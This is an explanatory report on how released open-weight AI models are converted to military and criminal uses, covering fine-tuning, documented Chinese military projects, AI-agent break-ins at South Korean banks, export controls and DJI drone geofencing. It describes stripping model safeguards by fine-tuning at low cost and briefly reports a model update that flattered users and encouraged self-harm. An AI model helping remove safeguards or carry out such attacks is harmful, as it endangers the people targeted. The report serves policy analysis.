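# Controlling the conversion of released AI models to military and harmful uses

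## What it means to repurpose a released model

Repurposing a released AI model means putting it to a military or harmful use that its developer did not intend or has forbidden. The problem arises mainly with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. A company may publish such a model for programmers and students, but an army or a criminal group can download the same file on the same day. Governments have faced similar problems with civilian drones and with industrial goods used in both factories and weapons programmes, but it is unsettled whether their remedies, or any others, can work on a file.

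### Weights, and what it means to publish them

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large set of simple processing units arranged in layers. The model's weights are the numbers that record the strength of each connection between units, and they are set during training. In the first and most expensive stage, pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound through the network and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. According to *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The resulting model fits in a set of files, so anyone who has those files has most of what the developer paid for.

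Developers differ in how much of this they share. Some keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests through a chat page or an interface for other programs (an API). Some of these developers also let customers retrain the model a little on those servers, under supervision. Open-weight developers post the weights on a public repository such as Hugging Face. People often call such models "open source", but Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that this overstates how open they are, since many developers withhold the training data or the full code. Outsiders therefore cannot rebuild the model from scratch, but they can change it, which is enough to repurpose it.

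The owner of a closed model keeps considerable control after release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and the company restored the previous version. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company with more than three million downloads a month. OpenAI cannot recall that model. Repositories can delete their copies, and Bengio and colleagues think deletion is a real barrier for many casual users, but anyone who has kept the file can go on using it or post it elsewhere. The developer also cannot force users to adopt a corrected version, so anyone who prefers the flawed one can keep it.

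Developers also lose the ability to monitor a model once they release its weights. Requests to a closed model pass through its owner's machines, where the company can check who the customer is, look for signs of misuse and close an account. *Geopolitical Considerations*, part of a 2024 study of open models by NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, reports OpenAI's account of working with Microsoft to disrupt state-linked hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 in their operations. OpenAI told the agency that it could not have done so had the weights been public, because the hackers could have run the model on their own hardware. For the same reason, NTIA concluded, American developers cannot tell when or how a rival state uses their open weights in military research. OpenAI could cut the hackers off only after detecting them, and NTIA also inferred from their use of closed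 models that adversaries may turn to these even when open ones are available.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, now perform nearly as well as the best closed models available to the public. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap by finding the first day on which a public closed model had matched each open model's score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had a score of 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

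Stricter tests tend to show open models lagging further behind the frontier. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in the spring, whereas the benchmarks DeepSeek picked for its own report implied about two. CAISI's figure for that model deserves more trust because CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results and included some that are not public, which are harder for a developer to prepare a model for. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running series from a research group that tracks AI progress, mostly gives estimates between those two. It put the lag at an average of four months in general ability in May 2026, about seven months in visual and spatial reasoning in September, and six to seven months in cyber skills in October. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found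 in July that open models were four to five months behind on narrow hacking tasks, compared with six to ten months in its 2025 tests.

That makes a gap of between three and eight months, depending on the test and the model. Raschka notes that laboratories may also hold private models that are further ahead. How much the delay matters depends on the use. Half a year may matter a great deal to someone hunting for unknown flaws in a rival's software, because the defenders can use the better model in the meantime. It matters very little to someone who wants to sort and translate captured documents.

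### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples to change what it does. Someone who wants a model that answers questions about artillery maintenance first collects examples, typically questions paired with the answers they want. A program feeds a batch of questions into the model and measures how likely the model was to produce those answers. For each weight, it then works out whether a slightly higher or lower value would have made the answers more likely, shifts the weight a little in that direction, and repeats the process with the next batch. When the model's answers are good enough, the user saves the new weights. The result is a derivative, a model made by altering another model's weights, and it keeps most of what the original learned in pre-training.

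Adjusting every weight this way takes about 128 gigabytes of memory for a model of 8 billion parameters, according to *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), far more than an ordinary computer has. The standard shortcut is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which keeps the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. The weights in one part of a network form a matrix W, a grid with perhaps 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA trains two much smaller matrices, B, with 4,096 rows and, say, 8 columns, and A, with 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Their product BA has the same shape as W, and the fine-tuned model uses W + BA in place of W. Together, B and A hold only 65,536 numbers, 256 times fewer than W.

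Savings of this size let a single user fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model on one consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. The leading open-weight models are many times larger and need server hardware even to run. Still, fine-tuning takes a small fraction of the resources used in the original training, because someone else has already done the pre-training.

### Three kinds of repurposing

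The easiest way to repurpose a model is to use it unchanged. Much of the work in a military headquarters is reading, summarising, translating and planning, and a model that does these things for an insurance company can do them for a brigade. An artillery unit can likewise use the same model as a haulage firm to find lorries in aerial photographs. Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that the debate about dangerous uses of AI has focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and neglected existing military uses, namely intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance. They see no reliable way to keep commercial models from contributing to that work.

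Such repurposing may have been limited when Khlaaf and her co-authors wrote. *The GPT Dilemma*, also published in 2024, described the military integration of such models as very limited, partly because deploying them in military settings was costly and uncertain, and noted that military drones run on different models from those of the leading AI companies. Although adoption was limited, *The GPT Dilemma* takes a similar view to Khlaaf and her co-authors on whether the models' abilities carry over to military use. It argues that skill in research and analysis is useful in many sectors, so limits on weapons platforms are more workable than limits on models.

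When a released model lacks the knowledge for a specialist military task, usually of doctrine, equipment and procedure, fine-tuning can supply it. *EdgeRunner 20B* (2025) describes a version of OpenAI's small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b trained on 1.6 million records from military documents and websites. On four military test sets, covering combat arms, combat medicine, cyber operations and general military knowledge, it matched or beat GPT-5, then a leading closed model, with two exceptions at particular settings. Its scores on general tests barely fell. The model's makers also wrote the military tests, so the comparison may somewhat overstate its performance. The model is small enough to run on a device with no network connection, where no outsider can monitor its use. Nothing suggests that this conversion broke a rule, and any army with its own manuals could use the same method, as Chinese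 researchers had already shown with ChatBIT, a military model based on Meta's Llama.

Another way to repurpose a model is to remove its safeguards, the training or filters meant to stop it from helping with harmful tasks. Someone who runs the model himself can switch off any filters outside it. Trained refusals take more work to remove, which he does by fine-tuning the model on examples in which it complies. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, and that altered image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, put the cost of removing the safeguards from a recent model by the Chinese company Zhipu at a few thousand dollars in computing.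 A model's tamper resistance is the effort it takes to remove its safeguards or restore a capability the developer left out. Specialist fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards by accident. Özcan and colleagues note that small and seemingly harmless changes can weaken a model's safety training without the user noticing or standard tests detecting it.

Most military uses need only the unchanged model or one fine-tuned for a specialist task. Developers train their models to refuse help with a nerve agent, but not with a translation or a supply plan, and a model that refused those would be hard to sell. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) found that current models refuse many legitimate military questions, particularly about violence, terrorism and military technology, so some soldiers run into safeguards and have a reason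 to remove them. But even a safeguard that nobody could remove would not affect most military repurposing.

### Export control and chokepoints

States have long regulated things that are harmless in most hands. Their main instrument is export control, a legal requirement to get a licence before sending certain items abroad. Governments publish lists of dual-use items, which are goods, software and know-how with both civilian and military uses. They define many of these items by technical thresholds, such as the precision of a machine tool. About forty states agree on a common list through the Wassenaar Arrangement and then apply it in their own law. An exporter of a listed item must usually tell the licensing authority who the buyer is and what the item is for. The authority then approves the sale, attaches conditions or refuses.

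No list can contain everything a weapons programme might want, so most systems add an end-use control, or catch-all. Under such a rule, exporters need a licence even for an unlisted item if they know, or the government has told them, that it is going to a forbidden use such as missile production. Some rules depend on the buyer instead. For example, exporters need a licence to send specified items to organisations on the US Commerce Department's Entity List, which includes Zhipu.

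The persistent weakness of all these rules is diversion, the movement of an item from a permitted buyer or use to a forbidden one. For example, a trading company in a third country might order electronics meant for washing machines and send them to an arms factory. Authorities respond by requiring signed statements from the end user, inspecting the buyer's premises and penalizing sellers who ignored warning signs. All of these measures depend on a seller dealing with a buyer. A developer who posts model weights on a public website doesn't choose who gets them or collect signed statements, and most US export rules have long excluded published information.

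Whether a rule can work at a given step depends on whether that step is a chokepoint, and one can test for this:

- **Hard to avoid.** Users have no other route at a price they would pay.
- **Few controllers.** The parties in charge of the step are few enough for a government to supervise, or for them to agree among themselves.
- **Visible violations.** Someone who can act on a breach has a fair chance of noticing it.

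The servers of a closed model do well on all of these tests. Every request to the model goes through them, one company runs or rents them, and its records show what each account asked for. Publishing the model removes that chokepoint, so anyone who wants to control an open-weight model has to find another, whether before release, in the law, at the repository or in the supply of computing power. A control can pass these tests to different degrees. Deleting a file from a repository fails the first test against a determined user but may still be worth doing against a casual one.

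Drones and dual-use goods are useful comparisons because people have already tried to control them at such steps, under pressure, and those attempts are documented. Commercial drone makers sold a civilian product, objected when armies started using it, and had technical means of restricting it. Licensing offices have spent decades tracking goods that most buyers want for legitimate purposes.

A released model differs from military hardware such as drones mainly in how little another copy costs. An army that loses drones must buy more, and each purchase gives a seller, a bank or a customs officer another chance to stop it. If controls stop half the shipments, fewer drones reach the front. A model file has to get through only once, because copying it then costs almost nothing. Blocking half of all downloads does nothing against a user who already has the file. Copies are also harder to find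 afterwards. The House Homeland Security Committee compared AI models with drones from the Chinese maker DJI and with Huawei's network equipment, which Congress is paying $5 billion to have American carriers remove and replace. An owner can physically remove a drone or a radio, but users can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products that do not disclose where it came from. The committee was concerned about Chinese models in American companies, but derivatives of American models are just as hard to trace in China.

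A model does resemble the drone in one respect. Each time users run it, they have to pay for the chips and electricity it needs.

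## Documented conversions of open models

Armies, police forces and criminals have repurposed open-weight models, but the evidence is much stronger for some cases than for others. Most of the known military cases are Chinese, partly because Chinese military researchers publish papers, file patents and buy much of their software through a public website. A research paper shows that its authors built something and tested it by their own standard. A patent application describes a design that may never have been built. A tender, which invites suppliers to bid, shows that a military unit wanted something, and a contract award shows that it chose a supplier. Proof of use in the field requires evidence from an operation, such as files on an attacker's server or parts of a captured drone.

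The Chinese military cases run from papers to contracts. The best-documented uses in the field are computer break-ins.

### ChatBIT

The best-known military conversion is ChatBIT, a chatbot for intelligence work. Six researchers from three Chinese institutions, two of which belong to the military's Academy of Military Science, described it in June 2024. That November, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024), a Reuters report, brought it to wide attention, and *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) examined it for the Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington.

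The researchers started from a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models. Pomfret and Pang call it Llama 2 but date it to February 2023, when Meta released the first Llama; Llama 2 followed in July. Cheung says the model was trained on one trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), which also fits the first Llama, since Meta trained Llama 2 on two trillion. So the base model was probably the first Llama, which was more than a year old and well behind Meta's best when the paper appeared.

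The team then fine-tuned the model on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president at Meta, told Reuters that this was "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of tokens behind most models, and doubted that it could have achieved much. The comparison is a little unfair, because those trillions are used in pre-training, which ChatBIT inherited from Llama. Vicuna-13B, the academic chatbot the researchers compared with theirs, was fine-tuned from the same base on only about 70,000 conversations. A set of 100,000 records is plenty to teach a model to answer in a given style, but it is a poor way to teach it many new facts, so Pineau's doubt has some force on that point.

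ChatBIT beat Vicuna on BLEU and ROUGE, two scores that measure how far a model's wording overlaps with that of a reference answer. Engineers devised them for translation and summaries, and neither measures whether an answer is true. A model trained on 100,000 military dialogues will tend to use the phrases of a military reference answer whether or not its answers are more accurate. The researchers also printed some answers side by side. Asked about the US Army Research Laboratory, ChatBIT described its work on AI, cybersecurity and drones, while Vicuna answered incorrectly. Asked how analysts relate a weapon's contribution to overall combat effectiveness, ChatBIT gave a detailed answer and Vicuna a superficial one. The researchers chose these examples, and a web search would answer the first question.

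Some of the alarm about ChatBIT came from a report that it outperformed models about 90 per cent as capable as GPT-4. That figure comes from Vicuna's developers, who claimed their model had 90 per cent of the quality of ChatGPT, as judged by GPT-4.

Pomfret and Pang note that the paper did not explain how it defined performance or say whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service, and Reuters could not confirm its capabilities or the computing power behind it. According to *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a study for the security firm Recorded Future, the paper warned that current language models invent too much to be suitable for direct use in open-source intelligence, the analysis of public information. The paper also listed strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions as uses to explore later.

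ChatBIT is good evidence that a military institute could convert an American model with modest means, although Meta called any such use unauthorised. It does little to show that the converted model was useful to anyone.

### Jamming, war games and police reports

In October 2024 another Chinese team, at the state aircraft maker Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC), described a more technical use of Llama 2: training a simulated aircraft to jam enemy radar in self-defence. The language model set the overall strategy, and a second program, trained by trial and error, made quick adjustments. Cheung reports that the combination raised the "reward score" in one simulation by about 25 to 31 per cent.

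A reward score is the number of points a simulator awards under rules that the researchers wrote, so a rise of 30 per cent means that the program became better at the simulation. The score does not measure how closely the simulation resembles an air battle, so it cannot show whether a real aircraft would survive longer against a real radar. Still, the AVIC work is closer to weapons use than ChatBIT is, because its model makes choices inside a simulated fight instead of answering an analyst's questions.

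Researchers at an institute of the arms maker Norinco used Llama 2 to direct computer-generated forces, the simulated units that ground forces train against, so that they would react less predictably to terrain and enemy movements. Cheung also describes studies of Llama in policing, including one in the city of Yueqing, where the model was meant to summarise reports, classify incidents and help officers set priorities. The evidence for all of these projects comes from papers.

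Patents show what institutions hope to build but offer little proof that they have built it. In December 2024 a state-owned defence research institute applied for a patent on a military language model that would learn from public sources, human agents, intercepted signals, maps and imagery, and technical intelligence, and would support every phase of intelligence work. Haver, who found the application, judges it "very likely" that the Chinese military and its suppliers have adapted both foreign and domestic models for intelligence tools, but only "likely" that they have bought generative AI for the purpose. Haver considers it unclear how effective the tools are, and adds that companies selling them have a reason to exaggerate.

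### From Llama to DeepSeek and Qwen

Since 2025 Chinese military buyers have mostly asked for Chinese models. In October of that year, Reuters reviewed hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records, in a report carried by the Jerusalem Post. It found a dozen tenders from military bodies that indicated the use of DeepSeek models and one that mentioned Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight model family. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, counted dozens of procurement documents in six months that called for tools built on DeepSeek. Both counts are small compared with the roughly 25,000 notices that the military's purchasing website publishes each day, and a few more Qwen tenders would noticeably change the twelve-to-one ratio.

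They did turn up. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarises military notices that investigators for two committees of the US House of Representatives had collected:

| Date of notice | Models named | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | GLM, from Zhipu | Office network, with local adaptation |
| January 2026 | Qwen and DeepSeek | Servers for an "intelligent command information system" |
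| May | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax | Writing software and agents on a network with no internet access |
| 2 July | DeepSeek or Qwen | Medical records and clinical decisions |
| 10 July | DeepSeek | Cyber range, a training ground for computer attack and defence |

The request in May shows why open weights are useful to an army. A unit can run models from four companies on a sealed network that those companies cannot access.

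*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick, quotes more of these requests. In August 2025 one unit wanted a DeepSeek system for translation, document writing, flight-path analysis and image comparison. Another buyer wanted DeepSeek to help command a group of unmanned vehicles, and a third wanted it for propaganda and "psychological attack". McFaul and Bresnick also describe a notice, which they date to March 2025, from a unit that wanted DeepSeek to help with "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" for a cyber range in Anhui Province. The House committees' notice of 10 July contains the same two phrases. The two notices may well concern the same project, so counting them as separate cases would be unwise.

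Cheung and Lau found that Chinese military authors prefer DeepSeek because it needs only modest computing power, which lets it run on Huawei's chips, and because it contributes to "algorithmic sovereignty", meaning less reliance on foreign technology. Civilian developers have also moved toward Chinese models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that by March 2026 users had posted more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen on Hugging Face, making it the largest model family there. Restrictions on American open weights would now deny the Chinese military much less than they would have in 2023.

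Some of the Chinese systems are derived from American models. McFaul and Bresnick report that a Chinese military laboratory asked in May 2025 for sixteen export-controlled Nvidia chips for research with "DeepSeek-70B" and Qwen-32B. The 70-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had published by then was a version of Meta's Llama, fine-tuned on answers from DeepSeek's much larger R1. If the laboratory meant that model, it planned to work with a derivative of Llama.

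Military researchers also use American models whose weights are secret. Baptista (2026), in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, reports on more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and finds that military researchers train domestic systems on the outputs of OpenAI and Anthropic models. This requires access only to the outputs, so withholding a model's weights does not fully prevent it.

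### Claims about what the converted systems can do

In May 2025, researchers at Xi'an Technological University said that a planning system using DeepSeek had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios, each with its own terrain and deployment of forces, in 48 seconds. They said human planners would have needed 48 hours. Reuters could not verify the claims.

There is reason to doubt these figures. Forty-eight hours for 10,000 scenarios is about 17 seconds each, too little time for any staff to read a map, weigh two forces and reach a judgement. Either the researchers invented the human figure for comparison, or "assess" meant something minor, like filling in a score. The machine would have spent under five milliseconds on each scenario, less time than a large language model takes to write a sentence, so the system either ran many copies at once or left most of the work to a conventional simulation.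 The reported speed also doesn't measure the quality of the plans.

In February 2025, Norinco unveiled the P60, a military vehicle that can reportedly carry out combat-support tasks on its own at 50 kilometres an hour. Officials advertised it as powered by DeepSeek. An exhibited vehicle is stronger evidence than a patent, but driving at speed depends mostly on cameras, sensors and control software, and the public accounts do not explain what a language model does in the vehicle. Reuters could not establish whether all the products in the documents it reviewed existed.

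A senior engineer at AVIC's Shenyang design institute offers better evidence of routine use. He heads the institute's science and technology committee and worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighters. Cheung and Lau report that in May 2025 he said his team was using DeepSeek and praised its potential for aeronautical research. This is a first-hand statement about work under way at the time, but it concerns a design office and does not show how much the model contributed.

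Writers at the Chinese army's artillery and air defence academy judged DeepSeek's R1 too large for small autonomous platforms. They considered V3 more suitable but weaker at reasoning, and found that it sometimes gave unstable or risky tactical advice, including assigning targets too aggressively. (DeepSeek made R1 from V3 and the two are the same size, so the writers may have meant a smaller derivative.) Chinese defence institutes also complained of uneven response times, results they could not reproduce on a strained network, and tests on too few cases. These criticisms are more credible than the praise because the critics had nothing to sell.

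### What the procurement studies counted

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. Most had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, and the team found none for a major weapons system. It concludes that the military was experimenting widely and was particularly interested in finding American ships and submarines and in countering American satellites.

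The team's figure of 9,000 covers requests that supported the development or use of AI or autonomous technology, including virtual-reality platforms, robots and data management as well as language models. The team excluded classified purchases, which it could not access, and did not count requests by technique or task. The sample also ends in December 2024, just before DeepSeek became famous for its R1 model. The figure is strong evidence that the military wanted many kinds of AI, but it gives little indication of how often the military converted an open-weight model.

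A companion study by CSET examined 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards from the same two years. The contracts went to 1,560 organisations, of which only 338 won more than one. Nearly three-quarters of those 338 were what CSET calls nontraditional vendors, firms that report no state ownership. These vendors won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned companies or the research institutions. However, eleven of the fifteen most successful bidders were state-owned or had defence ties. Most of the nontraditional vendors and research institutions were under no American sanctions, so a rule based on a list of forbidden buyers would not cover them.

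Cheung and Lau found that private companies won most of the contracts for DeepSeek tools. One of the largest winners was 100 Trust, a Shanxi firm that sells computers with Huawei chips and holds clearance for classified projects. The military has barred it from procurement for a year for submitting false bidding documents. A contract award is better evidence than a tender, but it does not prove that the supplier delivered a working system.

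### Drones and Western forces

Vision models, which find and follow objects in camera images, are more useful on drones than chatbots are. Good vision models are small, and developers have shared them openly for years. Two dozen of the tenders and patents that Reuters reviewed concern drones that would recognise and track targets or fly in formation with little human help. Beihang University, known for its aviation research, also applied to patent the use of DeepSeek to improve a drone swarm's decisions against small, slow, low-flying aircraft.

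The war in Ukraine provides physical evidence, since both sides take apart the drones they recover. Ukrainian military intelligence reported in 2025 that a Russian attack drone, the V2U, carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin computer and could search for targets by itself. The hardware alone is not enough to determine whether the drone used a public detection model, a fine-tuned version of one, or a model its maker trained from scratch, because the same board can run all three.

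American forces can convert open models lawfully and in public. In November 2024, days after the reports about ChatBIT, Meta allowed US defence agencies and their contractors to use Llama. The military model EdgeRunner 20B has fuller test results than any of the Chinese systems, but as with ChatBIT, the evidence comes from a paper by the model's own developers.

There is no public evidence that a converted open model changed the outcome of a fight in any of these military cases. The House committees did not identify any live operation in which the Chinese military had used DeepSeek. Such models could still be in use without public evidence of it. China has not fought a large war since these models appeared, its classified purchases never appear on the public website, and outsiders could not detect a staff officer using a language model to summarise reports.

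### Crime and espionage

Criminals have advertised altered language models since at least 2023, when a chatbot called WormGPT went on sale on hacking forums. Its seller reportedly built it on GPT-J, an open model from 2021. In 2025 the security firm Cato Networks examined two newer products sold as WormGPT and found that one ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, and the other on Grok, a closed model from Elon Musk's xAI. The harm from altered image models is more certain, because people have used them to make and trade synthetic child abuse material.

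The clearest use of an open-weight model in an attack came in the autumn of 2026, when someone broke into South Korean financial firms with the help of AI agents, programs in which a model plans and carries out a series of steps. By 14 October, regulators had counted 16 affected firms and about 100,000 exposed personal records (Park, 2026, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*). Shinhan Bank reported about 25,000 affected customers, KB Kookmin 119 and Hana 89.

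CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) traced the campaign to servers the attacker had used. Lee (2026), summarising the findings in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*, writes that the attacker ran ARTEX, a Chinese tool for automated security testing, mainly on DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. In separate sessions the attacker used Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6. CrowdStrike thought the attacker was probably a Chinese speaker motivated by money, but nobody had established the attacker's identity.

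This evidence is much stronger than a tender, because investigators had the attacker's own files, but it is less clear what it proves about open weights. Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026) quotes CrowdStrike's judgement that the attacker "likely accessed DeepSeek" through a reseller, a business that sells access to models running on someone else's machines. If so, the attacker did not download or alter the weights, and a company handled the requests and could have refused them. The House Homeland Security Committee presents the Korean attacks as an early warning about freely available Chinese models, but they only partly fit that argument, because one of the models was closed and the attacker probably used the main one as a paid service. Open weights still matter to such a service in one way, because any reseller can host DeepSeek's model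 independently, so DeepSeek could not have been certain of ending the attacks by closing an account.

The committee's point about the newest models' capabilities is stronger. It cites an American developer's finding, from September 2026, that Zhipu's latest open-weight model could build complete software exploits on its own, at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back from general release five months earlier. This capability makes worse attacks more likely, but the finding comes from a test and does not document an attack.

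Spies have also used these tools. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes a group that attacked several high-value targets with ARTEX, DeepSeek and another commercial model. CrowdStrike uses "Panda" to name groups it links to China. This case is the closest to proven use by a state, though the link to a government rests on CrowdStrike's attribution.

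On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. It attributed their falling cost largely to ready-made attack software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the agency named ARTEX as the tool receiving most attention. The agency did not say how many attackers ran a model themselves and how many bought access. The difference matters for anyone who wants to control open weights, because police can target a reseller much more easily than a file.

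Officials disagree somewhat about how much the models help attackers. South Korea's president said after the bank attacks that AI now lets people without specialised skills hack with ease (Smalley, 2026, *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*). The NCSC stressed that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses and that the tools gave a typical attacker more speed, scale and persistence at lower cost, but no new capability. Both can be right, because AI may give beginners techniques that professionals already have. The Korean regulator's inspections support the NCSC's emphasis on basic defences, having found security deficiencies at 130 of the 555 firms reviewed by 8 October.

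### What a converter needs besides the model

For a dependable system, an army needs several things besides the weights, and the Chinese record suggests that lacking them is now a bigger obstacle than getting access to a model.

Data is the scarcest input to these conversions. Chinese researchers wrote that Llama contained too little military knowledge and too little Chinese, and proposed adding military dialogues, classified documents, live operational data and corrections from soldiers. Much of that material is secret, which makes it hard to collect in one place and risky to put into a model that many people will use. Researchers at the Academy of Military Science listed the lack of suitable text and the difficulty of training on state secrets among the obstacles to building models for intelligence work. Even the much larger training set for EdgeRunner 20B came from documents and websites,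 not from combat experience.

Integration also takes money and time. A model that can answer questions about radar still has to receive the radar's data, in the right format, over a network that an enemy may be jamming. Contractors sell this integration. The unit that wanted DeepSeek for flight paths and image comparison could have got the weights for free, so it was asking a supplier for a complete working system.

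The hardware depends on where the model has to run. A headquarters can install a rack of servers, while a drone has a small board and a battery and cannot run some of the leading models because they are far too large. Units can compress a model or choose a smaller one, but they lose some ability, as the complaints from the artillery academy suggest. The requests for restricted American chips are a sign that some laboratories found domestic hardware insufficient or inconvenient.

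Probasco and colleagues note that the Chinese military wants decision-support systems partly to make up for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps. But someone has to notice when a model assigns targets too aggressively, and an officer who could not have made the plan will have difficulty finding its faults. Testing also needs specialists, and Chinese institutes' complaints about small samples and irreproducible results suggest that there are too few of them. Police forces appear to be at an earlier stage. Cheung and Lau found that they were using DeepSeek mostly for basic tasks such as drafting documents.

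A criminal doesn't need most of this. The attacker in South Korea had a ready-made tool, probably rented the main model, and needed no military data or secure network. A failed attempt was a minor setback, and the attacker could move on to the next bank.

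## Manufacturers' restrictions on commercial drones and how they failed

Drone makers have far more control over their products than publishers of model weights have over theirs, but armies converted the drones anyway. The best-documented case is the Shenzhen company DJI. *Drone Security and the Mysterious Case of DJI's DroneID* (Schiller, Chlosta and colleagues, 2023) reports that DJI had about 94 per cent of the consumer market in 2021. DJI also wrote the firmware, the software built into each drone, and could change it after a sale. It used this position to build in restrictions that would stay in place whoever bought the drone. Hobbyists, insurgents and two armies have since had reasons to remove them.

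### What the restrictions were for

DJI introduced no-fly zones in 2013, when few rules for small drones existed. The technique, called geofencing, stores a list of forbidden areas in the drone, which checks its satellite position against the list. According to Hunterbrook Media's *China's DJI, World's Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports*, a drone would not take off inside a zone, slowed down and hovered at the edge of one, and landed by itself if it got in. The zones typically covered airports, military bases, prisons and nuclear plants. In 2015, after a DJI drone crashed on the White House grounds, the company also blocked flights in the Washington area.

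Limits on height and speed keep hobbyists' drones away from manned aircraft and reduce the harm from a crash. A limit on distance helps keep the drone where its pilot can see it, as most countries' rules require.

DJI's drones regularly broadcast an identification signal, DroneID, which does not prevent any use of the drone but lets the police find someone who flies near a runway. The signal gives the drone's serial number, its position and the position of its pilot. In 2017 DJI began selling AeroScope, a receiver that picks up these signals from up to about 30 miles away. *DJI drone IDs are not encrypted* (2022) adds that the broadcast includes a code tied to the pilot's DJI account, from which the company could look up a name and an email address. The security writer the grugq (2022), in *A cool story, buried beneath bollocks*, points out that DJI developed AeroScope for Western authorities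 and that American regulators require drones to identify themselves.

The security expert Schneier (2015), in *Programming No-Fly Zones into Drones*, predicted that no-fly zones would fail in the same ways as digital rights management, the locks that publishers put on music and films. One skilled person can break such a lock, and everyone else can use the result. Schneier was right about armies, but the zones stopped many ordinary pilots. A former member of a counter-drone team, writing in Commercial UAV News, recalls detecting DJI drones in protected airspace "dozens and dozens of times" while their owners turned them off and on again, apparently because the drones would not fly.

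### No-fly zones over Iraq and Syria

Between 25 and 27 February 2017, DJI added large parts of Iraq and Syria to its list of no-fly zones. The Islamic State had been fitting bombs to consumer drones, and Iraqi forces with American support were attacking the group in Mosul. The National's *Drone manufacturer updates software to prevent devices being flown in ISIL territory* reported that this was thought to be the first use of geofencing to prevent flights in the group's territory. DJI did not announce the change. IBTimes UK, which published a researcher's map of the new zones, guessed that the United States and NATO had pressed for them. VICE News asked DJI about this for *ISIS will no longer be able to use DJI drones as weapons*, but a spokeswoman did not say whether anyone had requested the zones. She said that DJI had not designed the system to enforce the law or to stop deliberate misuse.

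A drone that never went online to fetch the new list of zones could still fly in them. Gizmodo noted that simple hacking would also get a DJI drone into a zone, and that the group flew other brands and homemade aircraft too. It suspected that DJI was mostly fighting bad publicity. Evidence that the zones had any military effect is hard to find. David Hambling, a journalist who specialises in military technology, writes in CTC Sentinel (2025) that the group's drones did little serious damage and that American jamming largely countered them. Jamming works regardless of a drone's software, so it did not depend on the zones.

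DJI did have stronger measures. When people altered flight settings in 2017 to escape the zones, it released a firmware update for all its drones and said its warranty would not cover damage caused by such changes. That August it went further with a new model, the Spark, which would stop working unless owners installed a battery update, as Vanian (2017) reported in *DJI Spark Drones Won't Work Without This Crucial Update*. A company that can ground a product line over a battery fault could in principle do the same over misuse, as long as the drones still run its software.

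In January 2025 DJI replaced most of its American no-fly zones with warnings on the pilot's screen, having made similar changes in Europe the year before. DJI argued that regulators now hold the pilot responsible, and that the zones had delayed emergency services, which could get instant permission from the aviation authority but then had to wait for DJI to unlock the drone. The authority told Hunterbrook that it did not require geofencing. DJI's reasons are good ones for lawful users, but the change also removed a barrier to careless ones, days after a DJI drone flying illegally had damaged a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles. DJI did not need a regulator's approval to remove the zones because no law had required it to keep them.

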